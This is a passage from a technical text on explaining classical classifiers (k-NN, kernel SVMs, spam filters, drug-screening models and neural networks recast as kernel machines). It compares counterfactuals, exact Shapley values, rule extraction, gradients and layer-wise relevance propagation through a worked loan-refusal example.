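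The tables of Artelt and colleagues don't cover kernel SVMs, but a short argument fills part of the gap. If the constant γ in a Gaussian kernel is large enough, the most similar stored case outweighs all the others combined, so an SVM with this kernel can reproduce any 1-NN classifier on yes/no features. Finding the nearest counterfactual for such an SVM is therefore NP-hard too. An SVM trained with a smaller γ has a smoother boundary and may be much easier to explain.

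Shapley values for Gaussian SVMs are easier to compute. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) gives a method for computing them exactly in time that grows with the square of the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature. The method relies on treating a missing feature as if the applicant matched every support vector on it, which no real applicant could do. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the same convention and took 0.3 seconds to compute nearly exact values for a related model with 5,000 features.

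### One applicant to answer

A hardness result means that no algorithm is fast on every possible file, but a particular applicant's question may still be easy. A laptop, for example, solved NP-complete problems for 1-NN. Conversely, a problem in P can be slow to solve in practice. For k = 5 and a thousand cases, the method for Euclidean distance has to deal with trillions of regions unless it can skip most of them.

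Many questions that an applicant would ask take little computation to answer under any model. Jane wanted to know whether her age had counted against her. The bank can keep the rest of her file fixed, enter every age from 18 to 100 and see whether the decision ever changes. That takes 83 predictions, whether the model is k-NN or a neural network. Questions become hard to answer when many features may vary at once.

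The bank can also try every short list of changes. With 23 yes/no features, there are only 2,047 ways to change one, two or three of them. If none succeeds, the bank knows that the applicant would need at least four changes, and few people could act on a list that long.

For numerical features, the bank can start from a past customer whom the model would approve, such as C, and move back towards the applicant, X. On the straight line from X to C, 3-NN starts to approve just beyond an income of 1.5 and a debt of 1.5. This point is 0.71 from X, compared with 0.50 for the nearest counterfactual. The bank can locate it with a few dozen predictions, but would then tell someone in X's position to reduce their debt unnecessarily.

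The bank therefore has to word its letter carefully. It can verify "this change would have been enough" with one prediction, but to say "this is the smallest change that would have been enough" it needs an exhaustive search or a mathematical guarantee, and common search methods provide neither. The kind of counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case seems to require only the first claim. The bank should also be careful about saying "you would have been refused whatever your other circumstances", because failing to find an exception does not prove that there is none.

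Artelt and colleagues recommend settling for a reasonable counterfactual, rather than the best one, in most applications. They argue that if an application requires an exact explanation, the designer may have to rule out some types of model from the start. Given the results above, that could exclude k-NN as well as neural networks, and a linear SVM would be the safer choice.

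## A spam filter and a drug screen: explaining support vector machines

A linear SVM is easy to explain because it has one weight per feature, and anyone who has the weights can see which features counted. Burrell's 2016 paper uses a spam filter to show the limits of this kind of explanation. The filter ignores word order. It reduces words to their stems, so that "remove" and "removing" both become "remov", and records which stems from a fixed vocabulary an email contains. Training gives each stem a weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the stems it finds.

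The stem with the largest weight was "our", at about 0.5, followed by "click", "remov", "guarante" and "visit". Burrell then gave the filter a Nigerian 419 email, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help in moving it. The filter labelled it as spam, but largely because of everyday words. A person reading the email would recognise a well-known scam from its story, but nothing in the filter's weights corresponds to a story.

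The list of words is therefore a completely faithful explanation, but few people would accept it as a reason. If the filter blocks a shop's honest newsletter, the shop can still use the list to see which words to remove. Because the weights add up, removing the words with the largest weights towards spam first changes the label with the fewest deletions. A scammer can use the same method to get a message past the filter without changing the fraud.

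A points table for loans is easier to understand than this, mainly because people already give reasons like income and missed payments. Whether weights make sense to an affected person depends on the features as much as on the model.

### What a Gaussian kernel takes away

With a Gaussian kernel there is no list of weights to read. The rate at which the score changes with feature j is

∂f/∂xⱼ = 2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(sᵢ, x) (sᵢⱼ − xⱼ)

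Raising a feature helps if it moves the applicant towards past customers who repaid or away from those who defaulted, and the most similar customers have the most influence. The effect of raising a feature therefore differs between applicants. In the worked example, the Gaussian model's slopes at X are 1.25 for income and −0.97 for debt, as one would expect. For the approved applicant at (3,1), they are −0.55 for income and 0.56 for debt. More income would lower this applicant's score by moving them away from C, and more debt would raise it by moving them towards B.

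The bank can still list the support vectors, which are B, C, D and F in the worked example, and the effect of each on the score. This is a faithful explanation by example, but the examples are odd. A, who had the highest income, and E, who had the largest debt, have no weight in the model, so they are not listed. In a trained SVM that tolerates some errors, the largest weights go to past cases inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, such as a customer who repaid despite looking like a defaulter. A real model may also have hundreds of support vectors, each with a small effect on the score.

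### Nomograms and extracted rules

Several older tools try to recover something readable from an SVM. One is the nomogram, a chart with a separate scale for each feature, on which the user looks up the points for each value and adds them together. Jakulin and colleagues drew nomograms for SVMs in 2005. The method needs a kernel that is a sum of separate terms, one per feature:

K(sᵢ, x) = Σⱼ kⱼ(sᵢⱼ, xⱼ)

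Changing the order of the sums, as with the linear kernel, gives

f(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ) + b, where gⱼ(xⱼ) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ kⱼ(sᵢⱼ, xⱼ)

Each gⱼ becomes one scale on the chart. Since gⱼ can be a curve, income might count for a lot up to a certain level and for little beyond it. A final scale converts the total into a probability.

The ordinary Gaussian kernel does not split this way because it multiplies its terms instead of adding them. The effect of income then depends on debt, so no single scale can show it. A designer who wants a nomogram has to choose a suitable kernel before training and accept that the model may miss patterns in which two features matter only in combination.

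Rule extraction works with any kernel. The designer uses the trained SVM to label the past cases and perhaps many invented ones, trains a decision tree or a set of if-then rules to predict those labels, and then measures how often the rules agree with the SVM. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, class this as surrogate model fitting, in which an understandable model approximates an opaque one, either everywhere or around a single case. Martens, Baesens and colleagues tried it on credit scoring in 2007, since lenders needed models that people could follow. They reported that the rules lost only a small percentage of the SVM's performance.

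A rule that agrees with the SVM nearly everywhere can still be wrong for the person who receives it. In the worked example, the rule "approve if income exceeds debt" matches the Gaussian model for all six past applicants and for X. But the model gives an applicant with an income of 3,000 and a debt of 2,000 a score of −0.03 and refuses them, because they are slightly closer to F than to C. If the bank's letter quoted the rule, the applicant could point out that they satisfied it.

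When the rules are almost as accurate as the SVM, the bank can simply drop the SVM and decide by the rules. Every applicant then gets an explanation that matches how the decision was made. Keeping the SVM could improve decisions only for the few applicants on whom the two disagree, and explanations based on the rules would be wrong for those same applicants.

### Gradient vectors

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, gave up on describing the whole model and explained one decision at a time. Their explanation is the gradient of the probability p that the case belongs to the positive class:

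η(x) = ∇p(x)

It has one entry per feature. Each entry's sign shows whether a small increase in that feature would make the positive label more or less likely, and its size shows how strongly.

An SVM produces a score, not a probability, and Baehrens and colleagues show that the gradient of the score can point the wrong way. Every term in a Gaussian SVM shrinks with distance, so the score approaches a constant far from the data. The Gaussian model in the worked example refuses a loan, with a score of −0.0003, to an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 7, who is deeper in debt than anyone in the bank's file. Its slope for debt is +0.0013, so the explanation is that more debt would raise the score. This is true, but the score would only rise towards zero and never cross it. An SVM with a bias b gives such people a score close to b, so the decision about somebody unlike any past customer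 barely depends on their features.

The remedy is to imitate the SVM with a model that does have probabilities. The SVM labels a set of points, and the imitation places a Gaussian bump on each. The estimated probability of a label is that label's share of the total height at x:

p(label | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over points with that label / Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all points

The designer chooses the width of the bumps so that the imitation matches the SVM's decisions as often as possible, and then takes the imitation's gradient. Because both sums fade together, the share does not drift back to a constant. With the bank's six past customers and a width of 1, the estimated probability of approval for the applicant with a debt of 7 is about 0.00007, and it falls as debt rises. The gradient now has the right direction, but it is so small that it gives the applicant little guidance on what to do.

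Baehrens and colleagues also tried the method on k-NN with four neighbours, used to separate versicolor irises from two other species. The imitation's labels differed from those of k-NN in about 3% of cases. Flowers of the other two species were both labelled "not versicolor", but for opposite reasons. One species had smaller petals than versicolor and the other had larger ones, so no single weight for petal size could explain both labels.

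The explanation describes the imitation, so it is only as good as the imitation's match to the original model. Baehrens and colleagues warn that the imitation needs care when there are many features. They had chemists in mind as users. In a test on predicting which compounds cause mutations, the explanations agreed with what chemists already knew about toxic groups of atoms.

### Exact Shapley values for a drug screen

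Jürgen Bajorath's group at the University of Bonn used Shapley values to explain support vector machines that predict whether a compound binds to a protein that drug developers want to influence. Feldmann and Bajorath (2022), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel*, used 287 compounds known to bind to the adenosine A3 receptor and 287 compounds that they drew at random from a large database and assumed to be inactive. They trained the model on part of the data and tested it on the rest.

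Each compound was described by 5,487 yes/no features. Each feature records whether the molecule contains a particular atom with a particular arrangement of neighbours, up to two bonds away. The Shapley formula therefore requires the model's output for 2⁵⁴⁸⁷ sets of features, a number with 1,652 digits.

The Tanimoto kernel, which chemists use widely, makes this unnecessary. It divides the number of features that two compounds share, I, by the number that at least one of them has. If D features occur in only one of the two, then

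K = I / (I + D)

The formula depends only on the two counts, not on which features make them up. All shared features are therefore interchangeable and receive the same Shapley value, and so do all the features that only one compound has. Suppose that i shared and d unshared features are already known. Revealing another shared one changes the similarity by

(i + 1)/(i + d + 1) − i/(i + d)

The change is the same for every set with the same i and d, so the method calculates it once for each combination of i and d, multiplies it by the number of such sets and by each set's share of the orderings, and adds up the results. For two compounds with 40 shared and 60 unshared features, this means calculating 2,440 changes instead of about 6 × 10²⁹.

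Feldmann and Bajorath illustrate the calculation with five features. One compound has the first and fourth, and the other has the first, third, fourth and fifth. They share two of the four features found in at least one of them, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Each shared feature has a Shapley value of 0.43, each feature that only one compound has gets −0.18, and the feature that neither has gets zero. These values add up to the similarity, since 2 × 0.43 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.5.

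The SVM's score is a weighted sum of similarities to support vectors, and Shapley values add up in the same way:

φⱼ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ φⱼ(sᵢ, x)

Here φⱼ(sᵢ, x) is the value of feature j in the comparison of x with support vector sᵢ. The bias has a separate entry.

Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, did the same for the Gaussian kernel. With yes/no features, the squared distance between two compounds is the number of features on which they differ, so the same grouping works. The amount of computation grows at most with the square of the number of features, and is usually far less because a compound and a support vector together had only about a hundredth of the 5,487 features.

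The Gaussian SVM classified 93% of the test compounds correctly. The Tanimoto SVM had a balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on active and inactive compounds, of 93%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 92% in both studies.

### What the values showed

Feldmann and Bajorath coloured the atoms of two correctly predicted active compounds by how much each contributed to the prediction. In both, the strongest support came from the central ring system, which resembles adenosine, the molecule that naturally binds to this receptor. The random forest highlighted similar parts, and a chemist would find these results reassuring.

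The explanation for inactive compounds was much less satisfying. The Gaussian SVM started every compound at −4.61 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a prediction of inactive. For the active compounds, the features they had added 11.65 on average and those they lacked subtracted 1.79, which was enough to change the prediction to active. For the random compounds, the features they had added only 1.46 and those they lacked made almost no difference. The model therefore labelled the random compounds inactive because of its starting value, even though their features, if anything, slightly favoured activity.

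To answer truthfully, a lender with a model like this would have to tell a refused applicant that no item in the file lowered the score, and that the model refuses anyone who is not similar enough to the customers it approves. American law requires specific principal reasons, and this explanation contains none. The random forest did not have this problem, because the absence of certain features counted strongly against inactive compounds.

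### Why SHAP gave different answers

Both studies compared the exact values with estimates from the version of SHAP that works with any model. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The bottom row compares SHAP with exact values for the random forest.

| What the values explain | Tanimoto study | Gaussian study |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of random cases with 15 features | 0.82 | 0.72 |
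| Similarity of two real compounds | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| The SVM's predictions | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| The random forest's predictions | 0.996 | 0.994 |

Mastropietro and colleagues concluded that SHAP approximates Shapley values poorly for SVMs and that users need the exact values. But SHAP and the exact method also define a missing feature differently. Feldmann and Bajorath explain that SHAP replaces it with a value from a randomly chosen background compound, whereas their exact method leaves it out of the similarity calculation. A low correlation between the two sets of values may therefore mean that the methods measure different things.

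The random forest results support this reading. For the forest, the exact method also filled in missing features from background compounds, and SHAP matched it almost perfectly with the same 5,487 features. Sampling alone does not seem to ruin the estimates, although a forest may be easier to estimate than an SVM.

Sampling can still cause large errors. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* isolates the effect by using the same definition of a missing feature for both the exact values and the estimates. With ten features, 200 samples gave a relative error of about 0.005, summed over the features. With 50 features, the error was above 9 for 200 samples, still above 1 for 10,000, and about 0.05 for 100,000. A designer who uses SHAP on an SVM with many features should at least check whether the values stabilise as the number of samples grows.

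The exact method for the Gaussian kernel also depends on a convention. Mastropietro and colleagues apply it to the same pair of compounds with γ = ½. The compounds differ on two features, so their similarity is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The method assigns 0.25 to each shared feature and −0.07 to each unshared one. Yet a shared feature never changes the distance between the compounds. It gets 0.25 only because the method sets the similarity to zero when no features are known, so a shared feature that comes first is credited with raising the similarity to 1. A feature that both compounds lack also leaves the distance unchanged, but the method assigns it zero.

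If the similarity starts at 1 instead, as it does in the more general method for product kernels, both shared features get zero and each unshared one gets −0.32. Both sets of values are exact, but a chemist would see two features that made the compounds similar in the first set and none in the second.

### Four kernels and ten targets

In *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations decouple feature attribution*, Roth and Bajorath (2024) extended the exact calculation to the Tanimoto, Gaussian, polynomial and sigmoid kernels. The polynomial and sigmoid kernels are also standard functions for scoring similarity. Every kernel reached an accuracy of at least 0.95 on a wide range of drug targets, so the predictions were little help in choosing between them.

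Different kernels mostly gave different explanations for the same correctly predicted compounds, and their values had only a limited correlation. When Roth and Bajorath mapped the values onto the atoms, the same part of a molecule could count for activity under one kernel and against it under another. A chemist using these pictures to decide which part of a molecule to keep could reach opposite conclusions from two equally good models.

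The group had found something similar in *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models* (Siemers and Bajorath, 2023), which trained 5,040 models to tell apart 21 pairs of compound classes. With training sets of 250 compounds, both methods had a median balanced accuracy of 0.98, and their predictions were hard to distinguish. But the two methods did not show the same pattern of feature contributions in any of the 21 pairs. The SVMs relied mainly on features that a compound had, whereas the random forests often treated the absence of a feature as evidence.

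In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) tested how much of the disagreement comes from the explanation methods. Their data covered ten drug targets, each with 1,305 to 3,858 active compounds, and had 2,048 features. They trained random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and SVMs with the Gaussian and Tanimoto kernels. All four types of model were highly accurate. They explained each model twice, once with general-purpose SHAP and once with a method made for that type of model, which for the SVMs meant computing exact Shapley values.

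The two explanations agreed closely only for the random forest, with a correlation of 0.97. More surprisingly, SHAP's values for the Gaussian SVM had a correlation of 0.94 with its values for the Tanimoto SVM. Its values for the neural network also correlated fairly well with those for the two SVMs, at 0.74 and 0.76. The methods made for each model generally agreed little or not at all with one another.

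This complicates the 2024 result, because the exact values change drastically with the choice of kernel, while according to SHAP, two SVMs with different kernels use nearly the same features in nearly the same way. One possible reason is that SHAP tests all models on the same kind of altered compounds, so models that behave alike get similar explanations, while each exact method uses a formula specific to its kernel. If so, some of the difference between the exact values may come from how each formula treats a missing feature rather than from how the models treat compounds.

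Lamens and Bajorath tested which values were better. In one test, they switched single features on or off and compared the change in the model's output with the value each method had assigned to that feature. All the methods did well on features present in active compounds. On features present in inactive compounds, only the exact Tanimoto values did well, while correlations for the exact Gaussian values ranged from positive to negative. In another test, they removed the lowest-ranked features and retrained the models. Accuracy held up well whichever method had ranked the features, so every method could find informative features, but the methods disagreed on how much each feature contributed.

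They also counted how many features made up 90% of all contributions. With SHAP, it was fewer than 20% of the features. With the exact SVM values, it was about 60%, or more than 1,200 features. A list of four principal reasons taken from the exact values would be accurate but would omit most of what determined the score.

They advise explaining a model with more than one method and checking whether the results agree. This is sensible for a research team, which can treat disagreement as a warning. But a lender has to send one letter, so if the methods disagree, someone at the lender chooses which explanation the applicant sees.

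### Exact values for other product kernels

The methods from Bonn require yes/no features, but a loan file contains amounts of money. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* removes this restriction for any kernel that is a product of one term per feature. It leaves out a feature by replacing that feature's term with 1. In a test with 50 features, of which only 17 affected the outcome, it took about two seconds per case, while sampling methods with 500 samples took about 30. It identified the 17 about as well as the sampling methods or better. The Tanimoto kernel is a ratio of counts rather than a product, so it still needs its own method.

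The worked example is small enough to try this by hand. With neither feature known, the four weights in the Gaussian model cancel and the score is 0. It is −0.86 with only X's income known, 0 with only the debt known, and −0.71 with both. The Shapley values are therefore

income: ½ [(−0.86 − 0) + (−0.71 − 0)] = −0.79

debt: ½ [(0 − 0) + (−0.71 + 0.86)] = +0.08

According to these values, X's debt counted slightly in favour of the loan. But when the reference was an approved applicant at (3,1), debt accounted for 21% of the same model's refusal. Reducing the debt below about 1.27 would also get the loan approved. The calculation is exact and needs no reference applicant, which removes one arbitrary choice. X would probably want to know how the debt affected the decision compared with a smaller debt, but the method compares it with a case in which debt plays no part in X's similarity to other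 applicants.

*QuadraSHAP* includes a benchmark of Gaussian SVMs trained on five collections of text, one of them spam text messages, with 5,000 word features each. Its method explained every test message in 1.5 to 24 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the earlier exact method did not finish any of them within five minutes. A spam filter's designer therefore no longer needs a linear kernel to get a prompt score for every word. However, the explanation is still a list of words, and each score now applies to only one message.

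### Who can check the explanation

A chemist can test such an explanation in two ways. The first is to remove the highlighted ring from the compound's description and see whether the model's prediction changes, which shows whether the explanation is faithful to the model. The second is to make a similar compound without the ring and measure whether it still binds, which shows whether the model has learned something true about the chemistry. If two kernels highlight different parts of a molecule, an experiment can show which part matters, and a wrong guess wastes some time and materials.

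The user of a spam filter can usually check its decision by reading the email. A refused loan applicant can't check the lender's explanation so easily, because they can't run the model or go back and change their income over the last five years. The lender doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, because it never made the loan, so nothing that happens later will show that a wrong explanation was wrong.

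The dependence on the kernel therefore matters more for lending than for chemistry. A bank could switch kernels, make nearly the same decisions and give many applicants different reasons, and no one outside the bank could tell. A counterfactual protects applicants better, because an authority can check it against the bank's model and it requires no convention about what a missing feature means.

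## Rewriting nearest neighbours and support vector machines as neural networks

Many explanation methods for neural networks start from the output and work backwards through the layers, but k-NN and kernel SVMs have no layers. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites both as three-layer networks that make exactly the same decisions as the original models.

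They had good reason to avoid the original formulas. As the loan example showed, the k-NN vote changes in jumps, so it has no slope to follow. A Gaussian SVM does have slopes, but they can point the wrong way because its score peaks near stored cases and flattens out far from all of them.

### A network that reproduces the vote

The first layer has one hidden unit for every pair made up of a past customer sᵢ who repaid and a past customer sⱼ who defaulted:

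zᵢⱼ = (x − mᵢⱼ) · wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = 2(sᵢ − sⱼ) and mᵢⱼ = (sᵢ + sⱼ)/2

The vector wᵢⱼ points from the defaulter sⱼ towards the customer who repaid, sᵢ, and mᵢⱼ is the point halfway between them. Multiplying out the unit's formula gives the squared distance from x to sⱼ minus the squared distance from x to sᵢ, so the unit is positive when the applicant is closer to the customer who repaid.

The other two layers pool these comparisons. With k neighbours, k being odd, a class needs q = (k + 1)/2 votes to win, and the network uses this number twice:

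hⱼ = the q-th largest zᵢⱼ over all customers i who repaid

g(x) = the q-th smallest hⱼ over all defaulters j

The bank approves the loan if g(x) is positive. For 3-NN, q is 2, and the nine units have these values for X:

| | A repaid | B repaid | C repaid | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D defaulted | −9 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| E defaulted | −5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| F defaulted | −9 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

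The second smallest number in the last column is −3, so the network refuses X, as the vote did. There is a shorter way to get the same number. Taking the q-th largest difference in a row picks out the q-th nearest customer who repaid, and taking the q-th smallest result picks out the q-th nearest defaulter. So

g(x) = (squared distance to the q-th nearest defaulter) − (squared distance to the q-th nearest customer who repaid)

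For X this is 1 − 4 = −3. It always gives the same class as the vote, because the class whose q-th member is closer reaches q votes first.

Unlike the vote, g changes gradually. If X's debt stays at 2 and the income rises, g increases linearly from −3 and reaches zero at an income of 1.5, the threshold found earlier.

### The SVM version

For a Gaussian SVM, the first layer compares pairs of support vectors and adds a constant, (1/γ) log(αᵢ/αⱼ), because some support vectors have more weight than others. The pooling layers replace the ranked choice with a soft maximum and a soft minimum:

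smax(a) = (1/γ) log Σ exp(γa), smin(a) = −(1/γ) log Σ exp(−γa)

These come close to the ordinary maximum and minimum when γ is large, and let several cases contribute when it is small. If the SVM has no bias, the whole network simplifies to

g(x) = (1/γ) log [ Σ αᵢ K(sᵢ, x) / Σ αⱼ K(sⱼ, x) ]

The upper sum runs over support vectors who repaid and the lower one over those who defaulted. (A bias enters as one more term in one of the sums.) The original score subtracts the lower sum from the upper one, whereas g takes the logarithm of their ratio. The two always have the same sign, so the decision never changes, but their slopes can be very different:

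| Applicant (income, debt) | Original score | New score | Slope for debt, original | Slope for debt, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, (3,1) | 1.19 | 7.8 | 0.56 | −2.46 |
| Refused, (1,7) | −0.0003 | −13.0 | 0.0013 | −2.02 |

More debt now counts against both applicants. Baehrens and colleagues had solved the same problem by training another model to imitate the SVM, but that model could classify some cases differently. The rewritten network always makes the same loan decisions as the SVM. Its scores are different, though, so if the bank also used the original score to set interest rates, an explanation based on g would not explain those rates.

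### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output score among the input features. It passes the score back one layer at a time, and each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. The shares that reach the input are the feature attributions. This takes a single backward pass, whereas SHAP runs the model on many altered inputs.

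In the rewritten networks, the pooling layers first divide the score among the pairs of past cases:

Rᵢⱼ = pᵢ pⱼ g(x)

For the SVM, with the settings Bley and colleagues recommend, pᵢ is support vector i's share of the upper sum, and pⱼ is support vector j's share of the lower sum. For k-NN, p divides the score equally among a band of cases around the q-th nearest in each class. The recommended band covers the k nearest cases of each class. For X, this includes all six past applicants, although only D, F and C voted.

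The first layer then divides each pair's share among the features. Feature f receives

Σ pᵢ pⱼ (x − η mᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ, using only the f-th entry of each vector

The setting η determines what the applicant is compared with. When η is 0, the comparison is with the origin, which is the average applicant once the features have been centred. When η is 1, it is with the midpoint of each pair. Bley and colleagues recommend 0.8 for k-NN. With the loan data centred but not rescaled, this value gives −4.0 for X's income and +0.9 for X's debt. X's income of 1 is much closer to the defaulters' incomes, while X's debt of 2 is slightly closer to the debts of those who repaid.

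A letter based on these scores would name income as the only reason for the refusal. But 3-NN would also approve X if the debt were below 0.5. Like the other attributions, LRP scores X's present debt, and an applicant could easily misread +0.9 as meaning that a smaller debt would not help.

The calculation is fast because the sum over pairs splits into one sum over the customers who repaid and one over the defaulters. With 500 of each, there are 250,000 pairs but only 1,000 terms to add up, and an explanation takes about as much computation as two predictions. The hardness results for k-NN still hold, because they concern finding the nearest counterfactual and the smallest sufficient reason, and LRP scores are not guaranteed to identify either.

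### Testing explanations by removing features

Bley and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, including medical images, wine, concrete and house prices. For each case, they removed the features one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranked highest, and filled each gap with a value that was plausible given the remaining features. After each removal, they recorded +1 if the model still gave its original answer and −1 if the answer had changed. The average of these numbers is the area under the curve. A lower area is better because it means that removing the features ranked highest soon changed the decision.

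For SVMs, LRP came first on six datasets and second on two. For k-NN, it beat both SHAP and occlusion on nine of the 11 datasets. Occlusion replaces a single feature with its average and records the effect. The table shows some of the k-NN results, including the two datasets on which LRP lost.

| Dataset | Occlusion | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
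| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| Diabetes risk | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.278 |
| Concrete strength | 0.792 | 0.791 | 0.751 |
| Rice varieties | 0.727 | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Car evaluation | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 |

An area of 0.189 means that, averaged over all stages of removal, the model's answer differed from the original about 41% of the time, compared with 7.5% for SHAP. The gap is large partly because the images have 784 pixels and changing one pixel rarely changes a vote. SHAP averaged over only ten random orders of removal, so many pixels probably received no credit. More orders would have helped SHAP, but ten already require nearly 8,000 predictions per image.

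Bley and colleagues used this same measure to choose the LRP settings, but on 130 artificial datasets rather than the 11 in the test. They also checked which part of the method helped. For SVMs, multiplying each feature by its slope worked better on the rewritten network than on the original formula for every dataset, and LRP improved the results further.

The measure uses only the order of the features, so it does not test whether the sizes of their scores are right. It also treats a feature as important if replacing it with a plausible value changes the answer. This is a reasonable test of faithfulness but suits an applicant poorly, because an applicant can reduce a debt but cannot have the bank replace it with a guess. No affected person took part, and an explanation could do very well on this test and still leave X thinking that only income matters. Fraud analysts who reviewed cases with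 eight versions of the Shapley value became more confident but not more accurate, so a better score on a technical measure is weak evidence that people will be better informed.

### Networks as kernel machines

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made the opposite connection in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine is any model that, like an SVM, adds up weighted similarities to stored cases. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. The computer works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the total error, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

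The argument depends on an unusual measure of similarity, the tangent kernel:

Kₜ(s, x) = Σ (∂f(s)/∂w)(∂f(x)/∂w), summed over all the network's weights w at time t

These slopes describe what happens when the network's weights change, not the applicant's features. Two applicants are similar if the same small adjustments to the weights move both their scores in the same direction. When training corrects the score of a past customer, it therefore also moves the scores of everyone similar:

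rate of change of f(x) = −Σ L′ᵢ Kₜ(sᵢ, x)

L′ᵢ is the slope of the error on past customer i with respect to that customer's score. Adding up all the changes from the start of training to the end gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(sᵢ, x)

Here f₀ is the untrained network, K is the tangent kernel summed over training (the path kernel), and aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are the training examples laid on top of one another, and that this makes the weights much easier to interpret.

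The loan network shows how different this similarity is from distance. If training adjusts only the network's two output weights, the slopes are the outputs of the two hidden units, which are (0,1) for X, (1,3) for E and (1,0) for C. X has a similarity of 0 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3 to E, 2 to D, 1 to B and F, and 0 to A and C. Yet E is further from X than anyone except A and had no vote in 3-NN, while C had a vote despite a similarity of 0.

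### Conditions and objections

Domingos's formula is exact only if the training steps are infinitely small. A real SVM gives each past customer one weight that applies to every new applicant, whereas the weight aᵢ in Domingos's formula depends on the applicant. This difference matters for explanation. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) traces it to a step in the proof that multiplies and divides by the path kernel, which gives the formula the shape of a kernel machine but makes the weights depend on x.

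Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found such weights difficult to interpret. They preferred the result one step earlier in the proof, that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. Domingos acknowledges in the seminar slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines* that the weights depend on the applicant, but adds that they do so "only through kernels". He is right, but a bank using the formula would still have to tell two applicants that the same past customer counted differently for each of them, beyond any difference in how similar they were to that customer.

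Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the need for tiny steps. They followed the network's path through each actual training step to get an exact formula. For a common type of classification error, this formula reduces to a single kernel machine with fixed weights. In a test on handwritten digits, their formula closely matched the network's predictions when they evaluated 200 points along each step, while the earlier approximation matched them poorly.

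Most networks learn from small random batches of cases, using more elaborate rules than plain gradient descent. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended Domingos's result to four such rules, including the widely used Adam. Their version has an error that shrinks along with the step size. It holds for the average output over the random choice of batches, but a refused applicant received the output of one training run. The proof also requires smooth networks, so it does not fully cover those that replace negative numbers with zero, as the loan network does.

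Guo and colleagues also show that the training rule affects the similarity. Adam, for example, gives less influence to weights whose slopes have been large in the past. Two banks with the same file and network design could therefore get different "similar customers" if their engineers chose different training rules.

### Would the similar customers mean anything?

The kernel is informative in very small cases. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a circle from points well inside it. The 100 training points most similar to a given point under the kernel were roughly the 100 nearest by ordinary distance. They then trained a network on strings of 64 positions, two of them marked, and it learned to tell perfectly whether the middle position lay between the marks. Strings were most similar under the kernel when they shared exactly one mark, but beyond that they found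 it very hard to work out from the kernel how the network separated the classes. They doubted that the kernel would be any clearer for images.

Bell and colleagues computed the contribution of every training case to some predictions on simple artificial data. Closer cases did not consistently contribute more, and cases near the boundary between classes had slightly more influence than others of their class. Most of the total reflected a general change in the network's internal representation, built up from a wide range of cases. If a bank showed an applicant the five customers with the largest contributions, those customers might therefore account for very little of the decision. The kernel also made stable, confident predictions far from the training data, where the bank would have no truly similar customers to show.

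The calculation is demanding too. Bell and colleagues saved the network after every training step and went back through every training case for each saved version. A lender that did the same would have to keep all its past customers' records, which a trained network can otherwise run without.

The similarity would be simpler if it stayed fixed during training, as it does in theory for infinitely wide networks, whose weights barely change from their random starting values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this case with feature learning, in which the network changes what it responds to as it trains. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that fixed kernels of this kind often outperform networks of ordinary width but usually do worse than conventional convolutional networks, the type long used for images.

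In an experiment in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, a small network always beat an SVM with a fixed random kernel on data with three useful features and up to 21 useless ones. Its lead grew with the number of useless features, and training pushed its weights on those features towards zero. Unlike the fixed kernel, the network had learned which features should count towards similarity. Someone using k-NN has to choose the features or learn a metric separately, but can then write down the chosen features or metric.

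### Does opacity belong to a type of model?

The conventional ranking classes k-NN as transparent and Gaussian SVMs as opaque. As networks, they have nearly the same first layer and differ mainly in whether the next two layers select one comparison by rank or blend several. That is a small difference on which to base so much of the ranking. Both networks can also have hundreds of thousands of hidden units, each of which indicates whether the applicant is closer to a particular customer who repaid or to a particular one who defaulted. Nobody could read 250,000 of these units, but each has a plain meaning, so having hidden units does not in itself make a model opaque.

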